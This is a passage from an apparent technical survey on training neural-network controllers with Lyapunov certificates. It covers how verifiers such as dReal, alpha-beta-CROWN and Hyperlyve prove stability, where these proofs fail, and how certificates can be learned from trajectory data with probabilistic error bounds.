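| Cart-pole | 4 | 0.93 | 306 | 330 | formal proof |
| 2D quadrotor | 6 | 45 | 6.6 million | 149,000 | gradient search only |

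The largest ratio therefore comes from a region that nobody has formally verified. For the quadrotor, the verifier could prove only that trajectories never leave a smaller set, V ≤ 0.2. The ratio of 330 on the cart-pole is better supported, although only one of the baseline's five runs succeeded there.

The comparison also sets the new method, which works in continuous time, against baselines that all work in discrete time. Li and colleagues considered two continuous-time methods but left them out because neither ensures the right action at the target.

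The baselines' fixed boxes explain part of the gap. In the paper by Shi and colleagues, the quadrotor's box has a volume of about 5,400, so even a baseline certificate that filled it would have a volume more than 1,000 times smaller than 6.6 million. A volume ratio of 149,000 amounts to a factor of about 7.3 in each of the six dimensions.

To find out which parts of the method matter, Li and colleagues removed them one at a time on the cart-pole and the quadrotor:

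| Training | Simulated trajectories converge | Gradient search finds no violation | Formal proof (cart-pole) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages, but random sampling | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Second stage only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| First stage only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Full method | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The percentages are success rates, and the first two columns are the same for both systems. Counterexamples alone never produced a working controller, even with the expanding box. The first stage alone always produced one, but its V still had violations.

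### How training fails

The loss can reach zero without producing a useful certified region. If V is at least ρ almost everywhere, the loss of Yang and colleagues is zero at almost every state, because hardly any state is in the region where V < ρ. During this collapse, the share of random states with V < ρ drops toward zero while the loss is very low. Shi and colleagues add a penalty whenever this share falls below a target, which they set to 10% for the larger systems. The penalty prevents a complete collapse but doesn't guarantee the target. The certified regions filled about 8% of the box for the cart-pole and 1% for the quadrotor with a fully known state.

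In other runs, the search keeps finding counterexamples because each correction creates new violations elsewhere, and the loss on the stored states stops falling. If a trained pair has to go back from the verifier to training many times, that is a useful warning. On Ledesma Martin and Pauli's pendulum, the bi-Lipschitz design passed on the first attempt with every seed, while the plain network with the added norm needed nine attempts on average.

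A few remaining violations can prevent a proof even if the controller works. On a 12-state 3D quadrotor model, Li and colleagues simulated over a million trajectories from their estimated region, and all converged. But longer gradient searches kept finding states where V rises, even after a long second stage.

Results also depend heavily on the random seed. When Li and colleagues reran the method of Shi and colleagues on the pendulum with a weak motor, it succeeded with two of five seeds. The method of Yang and colleagues gave regions with an average area of 1.36 on the Van der Pol oscillator, with a standard deviation of 1.57. The two-stage method succeeded with every seed, but the sizes of its quadrotor regions had a standard deviation of 4.7 million around a mean of 6.6 million. Shi and colleagues report only one region per system, so it is unclear how much their factor of 164 would change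 with other seeds.

The success of joint training depends largely on initialization. Ledesma Martin and Pauli report that training both networks from random weights often fails, because a random policy usually makes the closed loop unstable, and then no V can decrease along its trajectories. They first train the policy to imitate LQR, then train V for that policy, and finally train both together. Wei and colleagues also start from LQR. Yang and colleagues use the LQR solution to choose the states that the region should cover.

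Li and colleagues argue that this reliance on a good starting point keeps the regions small and makes the methods hard to apply to new systems. Their first stage takes the place of that starting point. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026), a method for systems whose dynamics depend on a changing parameter, uses two stages in the opposite order, first training on counterexamples from the whole domain to get a working controller and then enlarging the region.

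## Proving that a trained network satisfies the conditions everywhere

Training stops when a search finds no more violations of the Lyapunov conditions, but the search checks the conditions only at individual states. Suppose the search covers a six-dimensional box, and V rises along trajectories only in a small cube whose sides are a tenth as long as the box's. The cube fills a millionth of the box, so a million random samples all miss it with a probability of 37%. In twelve dimensions, a million samples would almost certainly miss such a cube. A gradient search does better because it moves toward violations, but it can get stuck at a local maximum of V' where V' is still negative.

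A proof also has to cover the states between the samples, for example by bounding how fast V' can change. In example A with u = -x and V = x^2/2, we have V' = -x^2 + x^4, and the slope of V' is at most 2 in absolute value between -1 and 1. At x = 0.5, V' is -0.1875, so this single evaluation proves that V' is negative at every state within 0.093 of 0.5. Verifiers all work with sets of states like this interval, and they differ mainly in how they compute the bounds.

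### Asking a solver for a counterexample

dReal is a satisfiability solver, a program that decides whether a list of constraints has a solution. To verify V, one asks it for a counterexample, such as a state in the box, outside a small ball around the equilibrium, where V' ≥ 0. dReal computes the range of each expression with interval arithmetic, discards every part of the box that cannot contain a solution, and splits the rest. If it discards everything, there is no counterexample.

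No algorithm can decide such questions exactly for all formulas with sines and similar functions, so dReal works with a tolerance δ. The answer "unsatisfiable" is exact and proves the condition. The other answer, "δ-satisfiable", means only that the constraints have a solution once they are loosened by δ. For the decrease condition, this could be a state where V' is -δ/2, so V decreases, but at a rate smaller than δ. The tolerance can therefore make dReal reject a valid V, but not accept an invalid one.

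These false alarms are unavoidable near the equilibrium. In example A, V' is above -δ wherever |x| is less than about √δ, so with δ = 10^-6 dReal cannot confirm that V decreases within about 0.001 of the origin. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Hyperlyve* that dReal's tolerance forces the tool Fossil to exclude the region within about 0.0001 of the equilibrium.

dReal's running time also rises steeply with the size of the network. Wei and colleagues used it to check the decrease condition for a pendulum. With a two-layer network for V, it took about 989 seconds in two runs and exceeded an hour in the other two. With three layers, it never finished within an hour.

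### Mixed-integer programs and linear regions

If a network's only nonlinearity is max(0, a), it becomes linear once we know which neurons are active, meaning that their input a is positive. A mixed-integer program represents this choice with a variable b that can only be 0 or 1. Suppose a lies between l < 0 and u > 0. The neuron's output z then satisfies

z - s = a, 0 ≤ z ≤ ub, 0 ≤ s ≤ -l(1 - b),

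where s is an auxiliary variable. Setting b = 1 forces s = 0 and z = a, and setting b = 0 forces z = 0, so the constraints describe the neuron exactly. The solver then maximizes V(next x) - V(x) over a cell of the domain. If the maximum is negative, V decreases everywhere in that cell.

The number of on-off combinations doubles with every neuron whose input can change sign. The program contains the policy once and V twice, at the current state and the next one. Ledesma Martin and Pauli divide the domain into cells, because in a small cell the inputs of many neurons cannot change sign, so those neurons need no binary variable. They also replace the dynamics in each cell with linear lower and upper bounds. This makes the computed maximum an upper bound on the true one, so a cell can fail the check even though V decreases throughout it. If V contains a square, as their bi-Lipschitz design does,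 the objective becomes a nonconvex quadratic function, which generally takes longer to maximize. Both of their test systems had two state variables.

Yarbrough and colleagues use the same piecewise linear structure differently. Their program, Hyperlyve, lists all the regions in which V is linear. It starts in one region and crosses each face to reach the neighbors, since crossing a face switches a neuron on or off. A linear function takes its minimum over a region at a corner, so V is positive away from the origin if it is positive at every corner other than the origin. The gradient g of V is constant within a region, so the decrease condition there is g · f(x) < 0. Only the dynamics and the policy are still nonlinear, and Hyperlyve checks the inequality with linear bounds and further splitting. For a pendulum with a neural controller, V had 37 regions, and training and verification together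 took 11 seconds.

Yarbrough and colleagues also proved that verifying a piecewise linear V is co-NP-complete. A violation is easy to confirm once found, but no known algorithm can always prove quickly that none exists. Every known exact method can therefore take exponentially long in some cases.

### Bound propagation by hand

The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN encloses each nonlinearity between two straight lines instead of describing it exactly. The tutorial by Li and colleagues gives the lines for a neuron whose input a lies between l < 0 and u > 0:

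αa ≤ max(0, a) ≤ u(a - l)/(u - l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. If a cannot change sign, the neuron is already linear and both lines coincide with it.

We can try this on V(x) = |x|, which is a network with a single neuron because |x| = 2 max(0, x) - x. Let the closed loop halve the state at every step, so that next x = 0.5x. Then

V(x) - V(next x) = max(0, x) - 0.5x.

The function max(0, x) - 0.5x is zero at x = 0, so we allow a tolerance of 0.01 and try to prove that F(x) = max(0, x) - 0.5x + 0.01 is positive for all x between -1 and 1. The true minimum of F is 0.01.

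With α = 0, the lower line gives F(x) ≥ -0.5x + 0.01. At x = 1 the right side is -0.49, so this bound is too weak to complete the proof. Splitting the interval at 0 raises the bound to 0.01, which completes the proof. On the left half the neuron outputs 0, so F(x) = -0.5x + 0.01, which is at least 0.01. On the right half it outputs x, so F(x) = 0.5x + 0.01, which is also at least 0.01.

With a better slope, α = 0.5, the terms in x cancel and F(x) ≥ 0.01 on the whole interval, so no split is needed. The "alpha" in the verifier's name refers to these slopes, which the verifier can optimize. Interval arithmetic cannot find this bound without splitting, because it adds the smallest value of max(0, x), which is 0, to the smallest value of -0.5x, which is -0.5, even though no single x produces both.

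The location of the split also affects the bounds. If we split at 0.1 instead of 0, the bound on the left piece is -0.04 with α = 0, so the verifier has to split again. Yang and colleagues changed the splitting rule of alpha-beta-CROWN to favor splits through the equilibrium, where F is close to zero and the bounds must be tightest.

For a deeper network, the verifier works backward from the output, replacing each neuron with its lower line if its coefficient is positive and its upper line if its coefficient is negative. This produces a linear function of the state that lies below F on the whole box. Its minimum, which occurs at a corner, is a lower bound on F. The computation takes about as long as computing a gradient, and a graphics processor can process tens of thousands of boxes at once. The verifier discards the boxes with a positive bound and splits the others, either along the longest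 side or along the coordinate for which the coefficient times the side length is largest.

Continuous time is harder because V' is the product ∇V · f, and linear functions bound products poorly. For example, if p lies between -1 and 1 and q = -p, then pq is never positive, but the standard linear bounds treat p and q as separate variables and prove only that pq ≤ 1. The verifier must also bound the gradient, which for a tanh network contains the bell-shaped derivative 1 - tanh^2. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* derives new linear bounds for such curves, because combining the existing ones for squares and tanh gave bounds that were too loose.

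Wei and colleagues use curvature instead of lines. For a smooth function Φ on a box with midpoint m and half-widths v_i, they use the bound

Φ(x) ≥ Φ(m) - Σ |∂Φ/∂x_i (m)| v_i - (H/2)|v|^2,

where H is the limit on the second derivatives that follows from their networks' maximum steepness. Halving the box divides the curvature term by four. A bound that uses only a global limit on the steepness improves by a factor of two.

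### A condition that can be checked on a box

These verifiers work on boxes, but the proof needs V to decrease only on a sublevel set, whose shape depends on V. Yang and colleagues therefore verify the same condition that their training loss expresses. Every state x in the box must satisfy at least one of the following:

- V(next x) ≤ (1 - κ)V(x), and next x lies in the box.
- V(x) ≥ ρ.

If a state in the box has V < ρ, the second alternative is false, so the first must hold. The next state is then also in the box and has a smaller V, so the same argument applies to it. V therefore shrinks by at least the factor 1 - κ at every step, and the state converges to the target.

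We can check this on their example from the previous section, where next x = 0.9x, V = |x|^2 and the box is the square with corners (±1, ±1). With κ = 0.1, V(next x) = 0.81V(x) is less than 0.9V(x), and 0.9x lies in the square whenever x does. The first alternative therefore holds at every state. Since V is at most 2 in the square, any ρ above 2 certifies the whole square. The older approach can only use ρ up to 1, the smallest value of V on the square's edge.

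The requirement that the next state lie in the box is essential. Suppose each step also rotates the state by 45 degrees. V falls as before, but the corner (1, 1) moves to a point on a coordinate axis at distance 1.27 from the origin, which is outside the box. The condition holds only for ρ up to 1/0.81 ≈ 1.23. This certifies the part of the disc of radius 1.11 that lies in the box, which is still more than the older approach certifies.

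In continuous time, a trajectory can leave the box only through its boundary. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* therefore requires the velocity to point inward at every boundary state with V ≤ c2, the level that defines the certified region. For the double integrator, x1' = x2 and x2' = u, no controller can make the velocity point inward on the half of the right edge where x2 > 0, because x1 increases there for any u. The condition can therefore hold only if V > c2 on that part of the edge. The same applies to any mechanical system whose state includes positions and velocities.

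### The gap at the equilibrium

V and V' are both zero at the equilibrium, so the slightest error in a bound prevents a proof on any box that contains the equilibrium. Splitting boxes removes the problem only in special cases like |x| above. For a smooth V, V' is usually about quadratic near the equilibrium. Halving both the size of a box and its distance from the equilibrium then divides V' by about four, but typically does the same to the error of the linear bounds. The verifier therefore needs about the same number of new boxes each time it halves the remaining distance, and it never reaches the equilibrium.

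One remedy is to leave out a small sublevel set V ≤ c1 and check only the states with c1 ≤ V ≤ c2. As before, this proves only that trajectories reach the smaller set and stay there. Inside that set, the state might converge to the target, circle it or settle at a different point. For the double integrator, the set that Li and colleagues left out had an area of 0.038, or 0.014% of the region.

The method finds c1 and c2 during verification. When the verifier cannot prove the condition on a box, the method searches there for a counterexample. If the value of V at the counterexample is close to c1, the method raises c1 just above that value, and if it is close to c2, the method lowers c2. These changes only shrink the band of states to be checked, so the proofs for boxes already checked remain valid. Earlier methods had to repeat the whole verification for each new pair of levels.

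Leaving out a ball rather than a sublevel set gives a slightly weaker result, because trajectories can leave the ball again. In example B with V = 1.5x1^2 - x1 x2 + x2^2, if we check only states at least μ from the origin, trajectories end up in the smallest sublevel set that contains the ball, which extends to a distance of 1.62μ. This factor would be larger if the level sets of V were more elongated. Wei and colleagues leave out a ball and prove this kind of result. Their systems have persistent disturbances, so the state could not stay exactly at the target anyway. For the pendulum, their ball had a radius of 0.3.

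To prove convergence to the equilibrium itself, one can cover the gap by linearization, as Liu and colleagues did with their small ellipse. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025), in *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, use V(x) = (φ(x) - φ(0))^2 + x^T P x, where φ is a network. Near the origin the first term is approximately (g · x)^2, with g the gradient of φ at 0. They do not train P but set

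P = αP1 - gg^T,

where P1 solves the Lyapunov equation for the linearized system. The network's contribution cancels, so close to the origin V is approximately αx^T P1 x and

V' = -α|x|^2 + terms of higher order.

If α is large enough, P is positive definite. Bounds on the second derivatives of f and φ then give a radius within which the higher-order terms are too small to make V' positive, so dReal only has to check the states outside this radius. The experiments, which included example B, used a radius of 0.0001 and a network with 512 neurons.

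The shape of V also affects the size of the gap. In example A, V = |x| gives V' = -|x| + |x|^3 away from the origin, which shrinks roughly linearly near the origin instead of quadratically. With a tolerance of 10^-6, the gap has a radius of about 10^-6, compared with 10^-3 for V = x^2/2. Hyperlyve's piecewise linear functions are also cone-shaped at the origin, like |x|, which may be why Yarbrough and colleagues could leave out a neighborhood that reaches only 10^-6 in each coordinate.

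### How long verification takes

Li and colleagues compared dReal and alpha-beta-CROWN on the networks from their two-stage training.

| System, continuous time | States | dReal | alpha-beta-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator with control | 2 | 39,265 s | 3.9 s |
| Double integrator | 2 | 359 s | 3.0 s |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 1,480 s | 3.6 s |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 1,709 s | 3.9 s |
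| Path tracking, large steering range | 2 | 114 s | 3.8 s |
| Path tracking, small steering range | 2 | 142 s | 3.7 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | no result | 76,443 s |
| 2D quadrotor, one invariant set only | 6 | not reported | 209,504 s |

Alpha-beta-CROWN was 30 to 10,000 times faster with two states, but it took 21 hours with four. Proving that the set V ≤ 0.2 is invariant for the quadrotor took 58 hours, even though the proof only has to show that V decreases where it is between 0.2 and 0.20001. For the 12-state quadrotor, the only evidence still comes from simulated trajectories.

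In July 2026, Wei and colleagues verified larger systems in continuous time. They used their curvature bounds to prove the decrease condition for a six-state 2D quadrotor in about eight minutes and for an eight-state robot arm in 9.5 hours. Both systems had neural controllers and bounded disturbances, and V was a two-layer network. dReal had no result after six hours on the quadrotor and twelve on the arm. alpha-beta-CROWN returned invalid numbers for the quadrotor and stopped with an internal error on the arm. The eight minutes are not directly comparable with Li and colleagues' 58 hours, because the networks and regions are different.

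Halving the maximum steepness of V reduced the time for the arm to 5.1 hours. But Wei and colleagues warn that such gains can be misleading. A flatter V has smaller values and a smaller V', so the same absolute tolerance makes the check less precise.

In 2024, Yang and colleagues had already verified their eight-variable, lidar-equipped quadrotor in discrete time, where the condition compares two values of V and contains no gradient.

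In November 2026, Hyperlyve found and verified a Lyapunov function V for a system with ten states in 77 seconds. This system was also in continuous time, but the problem was easier. It models an epidemic in a network of ten nodes, without a controller, and each state variable is the infection level at one node. If the linearized system is stable, a weighted sum of the infection levels is a Lyapunov function for this model, so a very simple V is enough. Fossil was faster than Hyperlyve with three and four nodes, but exceeded the one-hour limit with eight or more.

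Hyperlyve took 53 minutes on a robot arm with only four states and a neural controller. V had 3,010 linear regions, so each region took about one second on average. For the Lorenz system, which has three states and simple quadratic dynamics, V had 10,868 regions, but the whole run took 43 seconds. The arm's trigonometric dynamics and its controller, which had four layers of 64 neurons, therefore probably accounted for most of the arm's running time. Fossil and LyZNet both exceeded the one-hour limit on the arm.

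According to *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (2026), neural Lyapunov functions with exact verification reach systems with six to twelve states. This range is a rough guide at best, because a four-state arm model can take much longer to verify than a ten-state epidemic model.

### What a passed check can miss

The target may not be an equilibrium, as happened with two of the methods in the previous section. Besides the double-integrator controller mentioned there, Li and colleagues found a controller for a Van der Pol oscillator that outputs -0.0633 instead of 0 at the target.

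Example A shows how such a controller can pass verification. With u = -x + 0.1, the equilibrium again lies at about 0.101 instead of 0. For V = x^2,

V' = 2x(x^3 - x + 0.1),

which is 0.005 at x = 0.05. V rises there because the state is moving away from 0. A verifier that includes this state finds the violation. But if we leave out all states with |x| < 0.15, V' is negative at every remaining state with |x| ≤ 0.9, and the check passes. It correctly proves that trajectories enter the interval from -0.15 to 0.15. Anyone who concludes that they converge to 0 is wrong, since they converge to 0.101. Evaluating the closed-loop dynamics once, at the target, would reveal the error.

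A second mistake is to treat the whole box as certified when V decreases on it. Yarbrough and colleagues describe Hyperlyve as certifying the given domain. This is justified for the epidemic model, because infection levels cannot leave the range from 0 to 1. But the robot arm leaves its box immediately if a joint is at its limit and moving outward. Yarbrough and colleagues also test the stable system without a polynomial Lyapunov function, on the square where both coordinates lie between -10 and 10. As we saw, its trajectory from (1, 10) goes far outside this square before it returns. In such cases the check certifies only the sublevel sets of V inside the box, so it is misleading to compare the box's volume with the volume of another method's region of attraction.

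The verified model can also differ from the system of interest. A benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) replaces the equations of the 2D quadrotor with a small network trained to approximate them, so that max(0, z) is the only nonlinearity. More verifiers can then handle the problem, but as with the approximated dynamics of Dai and colleagues, the proof applies to the original equations only if the approximation error is bounded and accounted for.

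Finally, verifiers compute with rounded numbers. Suppose V(x) = F(x) - F(0) with F(x) = 1 + x^2. The next number after 1 that 32-bit arithmetic can represent is about 1.00000012. At x = 0.0001 the exact value of F is 1.00000001, which the computer rounds to 1, so the computed V is 0 instead of 10^-8. Rounding can also give a computed decrease the wrong sign. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos cite such artifacts near the origin as one reason they analyze that region separately.

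A verifier avoids false proofs caused by rounding error if it rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. With ordinary rounding, a bound is reliable only if its distance from zero is larger than the accumulated rounding error. Theorems about an algorithm usually ignore rounding error. For example, the proof that Hyperlyve never accepts an invalid V treats all of Hyperlyve's computations as exact.

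The invalid numbers that alpha-beta-CROWN returned for the quadrotor made it obvious that the verification had failed, so they would not lead to a false proof. An incorrect result that looks normal is more dangerous. Yarbrough and colleagues found that RPM, an earlier program for listing the linear regions of a network, gives incorrect results when many boundaries between regions meet at one point. In their own Lyapunov functions, many boundaries meet at the origin.

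## Learning a certificate from trajectories when the equations are unknown

Every verifier in the last section needs a formula for the dynamics f. For a robot in a physics simulator or a machine on a test bench, we may have only recorded trajectories and no usable formula. These data can support a certificate in three ways, each with a different guarantee.

| Use of the data | What the result guarantees | What it relies on |
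|---|---|---|
| Fit V directly to trajectories | V falls along most trajectories from new random starts | New starts come from the same distribution, and the system stays the same |
| Fit a model with an error bound, and certify V for every model within the bound | V falls at every state of a region | The error bound is true |
| Test a finished V or controller on new trajectories | Failures are rare among random starts | As for fitting V, and nobody used the test data to choose the candidate |

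### Fitting V to trajectories

The decrease condition contains f only in the product ∇V · f. Along a recorded trajectory, f is simply the velocity, which one can estimate from successive states. Boffi, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Stability Certificates from Data*, use this to train V without a model. They draw n starting states at random and record a trajectory from each. The violation of V along a trajectory is the largest value there of

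∇V(x) · x' + ηV(x),

where η > 0 is the desired rate of decrease. If the violation is at most zero, V falls at that rate along the whole trajectory. Training has to push the violation down to -γ on all n trajectories. The margin γ > 0 leaves room for trajectories that differ a little from the recorded ones.

In example A, with V = x^2/2 and η = 0.4, the expression becomes -0.8x^2 + x^4. On a trajectory that starts at 0.8 and ends at 0.3, its largest value is -0.064, which satisfies a margin of 0.05. If the recording continues to 0.1, the largest value rises to -0.008, and the same V no longer satisfies the margin. The expression is always zero at the equilibrium, so no V can keep a fixed margin along trajectories that come arbitrarily close to it. To avoid this, either the recordings must stop earlier or the condition needs a tolerance.

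Boffi and colleagues define the error of the trained V as the probability that the violation is positive on the trajectory from a new random start, drawn from the same distribution as the n training starts. They prove that this error is at most k/(γ^2 n), up to constants and logarithmic factors, where k is the effective number of parameters in V. The bound holds with probability at least 1 - δ over the draw of the training starts, which may be unrepresentative by chance.

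The error depends strongly on the distribution of starting points. In the example, the violation is positive only for starting points with |x| > 0.894. For the same V, the error is 10.6% if the starting points are uniform on (-1, 1) and zero if they are uniform on (-0.8, 0.8).

The theorem also assumes that all trajectories stay in a bounded set and that some V satisfies the training condition. It shows how the error shrinks with more data, but its bound is too loose to give useful numbers. With 1,000 parameters and 50,000 trajectories, the factor k (log n)^3/n in the full bound is already about 25, and the bound is uninformative once it exceeds 1 because it limits a probability.

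Boffi and colleagues computed their numerical error bounds from separate test trajectories. In their largest experiment, a random push hits a simulated four-legged robot, and a hand-tuned controller brings it back to standing. The robot's velocity jumps when its feet hit the ground, so they used the discrete-time condition, over 199 steps. They trained V on 50,000 trajectories and tested it on 10,000 others. Over 30 runs, the median upper bound on the error was 1.11%, at 99% confidence. When they instead set aside a tenth of the 50,000 trajectories for testing, the median bound was 1.99%.

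They also learned a contraction metric, a certificate that neighboring trajectories approach each other, for a system with six states. With 4,000 samples, the bound on its error was 5.85%.

If the system is incrementally stable, meaning that trajectories that start close together stay close, a small error probability can be enough to show that V decreases from nearly every state. If the starting states that violate the decrease condition fill only a tiny volume, they can't contain a large ball, so each has a valid starting state nearby. V must then fall almost as fast along the violating trajectory as along the valid one. This argument fails only near the edge of the sampled set and in a ball around the equilibrium, where V falls too slowly to offset the difference between the two trajectories.

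To shrink that ball to radius ζ in a system with p states, Boffi and colleagues need a number of trajectories proportional to k/ζ^(2p). With ζ = 0.1, this expression equals 10,000k for two states and 10^12 k for six. They note that this exponential growth in p is unavoidable without further structure.

### Allowing for errors in the simulator

Tens of thousands of trajectories usually have to come from a simulator, and the real machine behaves a little differently. Zhang, Tu and colleagues (*Adversarially Robust Stability Certificates can be Sample-Efficient*, 2021) therefore require V to decrease along perturbed trajectories as well. An adversary may add a disturbance to the velocity. Its size is bounded either by ε or by ε|x|, and the second bound suits modeling errors that vanish at the equilibrium. The violation is the worst case over all allowed disturbances. A constant disturbance keeps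 the state away from the exact equilibrium, so they subtract a tolerance from the violation, and V then certifies only convergence to a ball around the equilibrium.

The error still shrinks like k/n if the system is exponentially incrementally stable and the disturbance is not too strong. For x' = -ρx, a disturbance εx with ε > ρ makes the state diverge, so no V can certify stability.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a damped pendulum with 1,000 trajectories and η = 0.4. The worst disturbance is hard to find exactly, so they approximated it with one that always pushes in the direction in which V grows fastest. They then changed the system in four ways, for example by making the pendulum 10% longer and 10% heavier. On the changed systems, the robust V fell at rate 0.4 along the whole of every test trajectory, while the ordinary V did so along none. The ordinary V probably satisfied the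 condition by only a very small margin on the original pendulum. It may still have decreased on the changed systems, but more slowly, which would be enough for convergence.

### Turning data into constraints between samples

To cover every state, one needs an assumption about what f does between the measurements. A common one is a Lipschitz bound M, which limits how much f can change per unit of distance. If the measured velocity at x_i is y_i, then

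|f(x) - y_i| ≤ M |x - x_i|

for every state x. Each measurement thus confines f(x) to a ball, and f(x) must lie in the intersection of all these balls.

*Convex computation of regions of attraction from data using Sums-of-Squares programming* (Khattabi, Tacchi-Bénard and Olaru, 2025) illustrates this with a one-dimensional system. Near the origin, the system is x' = 2x(x^2 - 0.25), and M = 1. The goal is to find the initial states from which the system is in the target |x| ≤ 0.25 at time 1. The true set is |x| ≤ 0.34. The first run uses only the velocities at -1, 0 and 1, and the second adds those at -0.3 and 0.3.

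Some f that fits the three measurements brings starts up to 0.408 into the target. This is an outer bound, because starts beyond it fail for every allowed f. We can get an inner bound by hand from the least favorable f instead. With three measurements, this f is equal to x near the origin, so the state grows by a factor of e in one unit of time, and only starts up to 0.25/e ≈ 0.09 are certain to end in the target. The same calculation with five measurements gives much tighter bounds:

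| Measurements | Starts that reach the target for every allowed f | Starts that reach it for some allowed f |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | up to 0.09 | up to 0.41 |
| 5 | up to 0.32 | up to 0.37 |

Even five measurements don't show that 0 is stable. They are consistent with an f that is positive between 0 and 0.204, so the state could move outward from 0 and settle at 0.204. A Lipschitz bound and finitely many measurements generally can't rule out this kind of behavior near the equilibrium.

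Drawing these bounds by hand is already tedious in one dimension. Khattabi and colleagues use an SOS program that adapts Henrion and Korda's outer approximation. The program replaces f with a new variable y and requires v(t, x) not to increase for any pair (x, y) that the data allow. The true f therefore doesn't have to be polynomial, but the program has twice as many state variables. With 50 random measurements of a two-state system and polynomials of degree 10, the outer approximation came close to the true region, though another random set of 50 visibly changed its shape. They also outline a program for inner approximations but did not run it, so they did not certify any starting point as safe. A large M or a long time horizon also weakens the result, because the data then constrain f very little.

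M has to come from outside the data. However dense the measurements are, f could have a narrow spike between two of them.

### How many measurements a grid needs

Suppose that we know example A only through measurements and the bound M = 2 on (-1, 1). Five measurements, at x = 0.18, 0.34, 0.5, 0.66 and 0.82, are enough to prove that f is negative from 0.1 to 0.9. These points are 0.16 apart, so we need to show that f is negative within 0.08 of each one. The measured velocity closest to zero is -0.174, at x = 0.18, so f is negative within 0.174/2 = 0.087 of that point. With five more measurements at the corresponding negative values of x, we can prove that V = x^2/2 decreases wherever 0.1 ≤ |x| ≤ 0.9.

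A grid with ten points per axis has 100 points in two dimensions, a million in six and 10^12 in twelve. Even 10^12 points are too few, because the corners of a grid cell lie farther from its center as the dimension rises. To keep that distance the same as in one dimension, a twelve-dimensional grid must be √12 ≈ 3.5 times finer along each axis, which takes about 3 × 10^18 points.

### Fitting a model from a known list of terms

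Far fewer measurements are enough if we know which terms can occur in the equations. *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) assumes that f(x, u) = A Z(x, u), where Z is a known list of functions and A is an unknown matrix of coefficients. Without noise, the data determine A exactly once they include as many linearly independent values of Z as Z has entries.

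One of their examples is an electromagnet that holds an iron ball in the air. The states are the magnetic flux in the coil, the air gap and the ball's momentum. They took 50 noise-free samples of the state, the input and the state's rate of change, and used a list of six terms: the three states, the input and two products. They then trained a controller and V together, each a network with one hidden layer of 80 neurons, by searching for counterexamples.

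After scaling the domain to the cube from -1 to 1, dReal proved the Lyapunov conditions everywhere outside a ball of radius 0.04. Inside it, Hu and colleagues relied on linearization, which is valid if the second derivatives of the closed loop are small enough. They estimated these derivatives by taking the largest value over many sampled states, which allowed a ball of radius up to 0.0617, but the true maximum could be higher. The formal proof therefore covers only convergence to a small neighborhood of the equilibrium, and convergence from there to the equilibrium itself depends on the sampled estimate. An interval bound on the second derivatives would make this part of the proof rigorous too.

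For noisy data, they require V to fall for every A that the measurements allow. In one dimension, suppose we know that x' = ax and measure a velocity of -0.5 at x = 0.5, with an error of at most 0.01. Then a lies between -1.02 and -0.98, and V = x^2/2 falls at every x except 0. The uncertainty in f is proportional to |x|, so the proof works arbitrarily close to the equilibrium, which a Lipschitz bound alone did not allow.

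In general, the noise can raise V' by an amount that depends on the gradient of V and on how well the data determine A, so V has to decrease faster than this under the fitted model. Hu and colleagues verified such a V for a pendulum, outside a small ball, using 50 samples with errors of up to 0.01 in each velocity component. More samples made the condition harder to satisfy, because Hu and colleagues bounded the total noise by a quantity that grows with the number of samples. They could still certify the pendulum with 1,000 samples.

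All of this depends on which terms are in Z. If Z omits a friction term, the noise bound may not cover the resulting error in the fitted model, and dReal will check the Lyapunov conditions for the wrong equations.

### Learning the dynamics and the region of attraction together

Harting, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction*, need neither a list of terms nor an error bound. They train a network for the dynamics and another for V at the same time. At every state, a final layer removes the part of the predicted velocity that points along ∇V and replaces it so that

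V' = -φ(1 - V^2),

with φ positive away from the equilibrium. This is Zubov's equation in its tanh form. The region of attraction of the learned model is therefore exactly the set V < 1, whatever the weights are.

The true system may have a different region, and training is meant to make the two match. One loss term compares predicted and recorded trajectories. Another raises V at starting points inside the set V < 1 whose recorded trajectories leave the set, and a third lowers V at starting points outside the set whose trajectories enter it.

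The table compares the learned region with the region from a degree-6 SOS function. Accuracy is the share of test states that a method puts on the correct side of the boundary.

| System | Accuracy, learned | Accuracy, SOS | States in the learned region that really converge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example B | 98.8% | 93.3% | 100.0% |
| Example B with the damping term tripled | 97.9% | 84.8% | 99.3% |
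| Two-machine power system | 96.5% | 64.8% | 96.7% |

The learned regions are more accurate, but on the power system about one state in thirty inside the learned region doesn't converge, while every tested state in the SOS regions converged. The SOS method needs the equations, and its low accuracy on the power system again comes from running it on a Taylor expansion of the sine. The learned model is better for a user who wants a good map of the region of attraction, but it is not a certificate for the true system, because Harting and colleagues do not bound the difference between the model and the system.

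### Testing a finished candidate

Suppose that a finished controller fails from a random start with an unknown probability p. The chance that n independent tests all succeed is (1 - p)^n, which is at most e^(-pn). This upper bound is 5% when pn = ln 20 ≈ 3.0, and smaller when p is larger. So if all n tests succeed, p is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence.

For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. If all 10,000 tests had passed, the bound for the four-legged robot would have been 0.046%. The reported bound of 1.11% corresponds to about 80 failures.

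Unlike the training bound, 3/n doesn't depend on the number of parameters, the dimension or the form of the controller. But it holds only if the candidate is fixed before the test. Someone who tests 100 candidates on the same data and keeps one with no violations has had 100 chances of a lucky result, so the bound rises to ln(2000)/n ≈ 7.6/n.

For the 12-state quadrotor, more than a million simulated trajectories all converged. If their initial states were independent, the failure probability is below about 3 in a million at 95% confidence. This is a strong result for ordinary operation, provided that the initial states in use resemble those in the test. If no initial state is more than 1,000 times as likely in use as in the test, the failure probability is still below about 0.3%.

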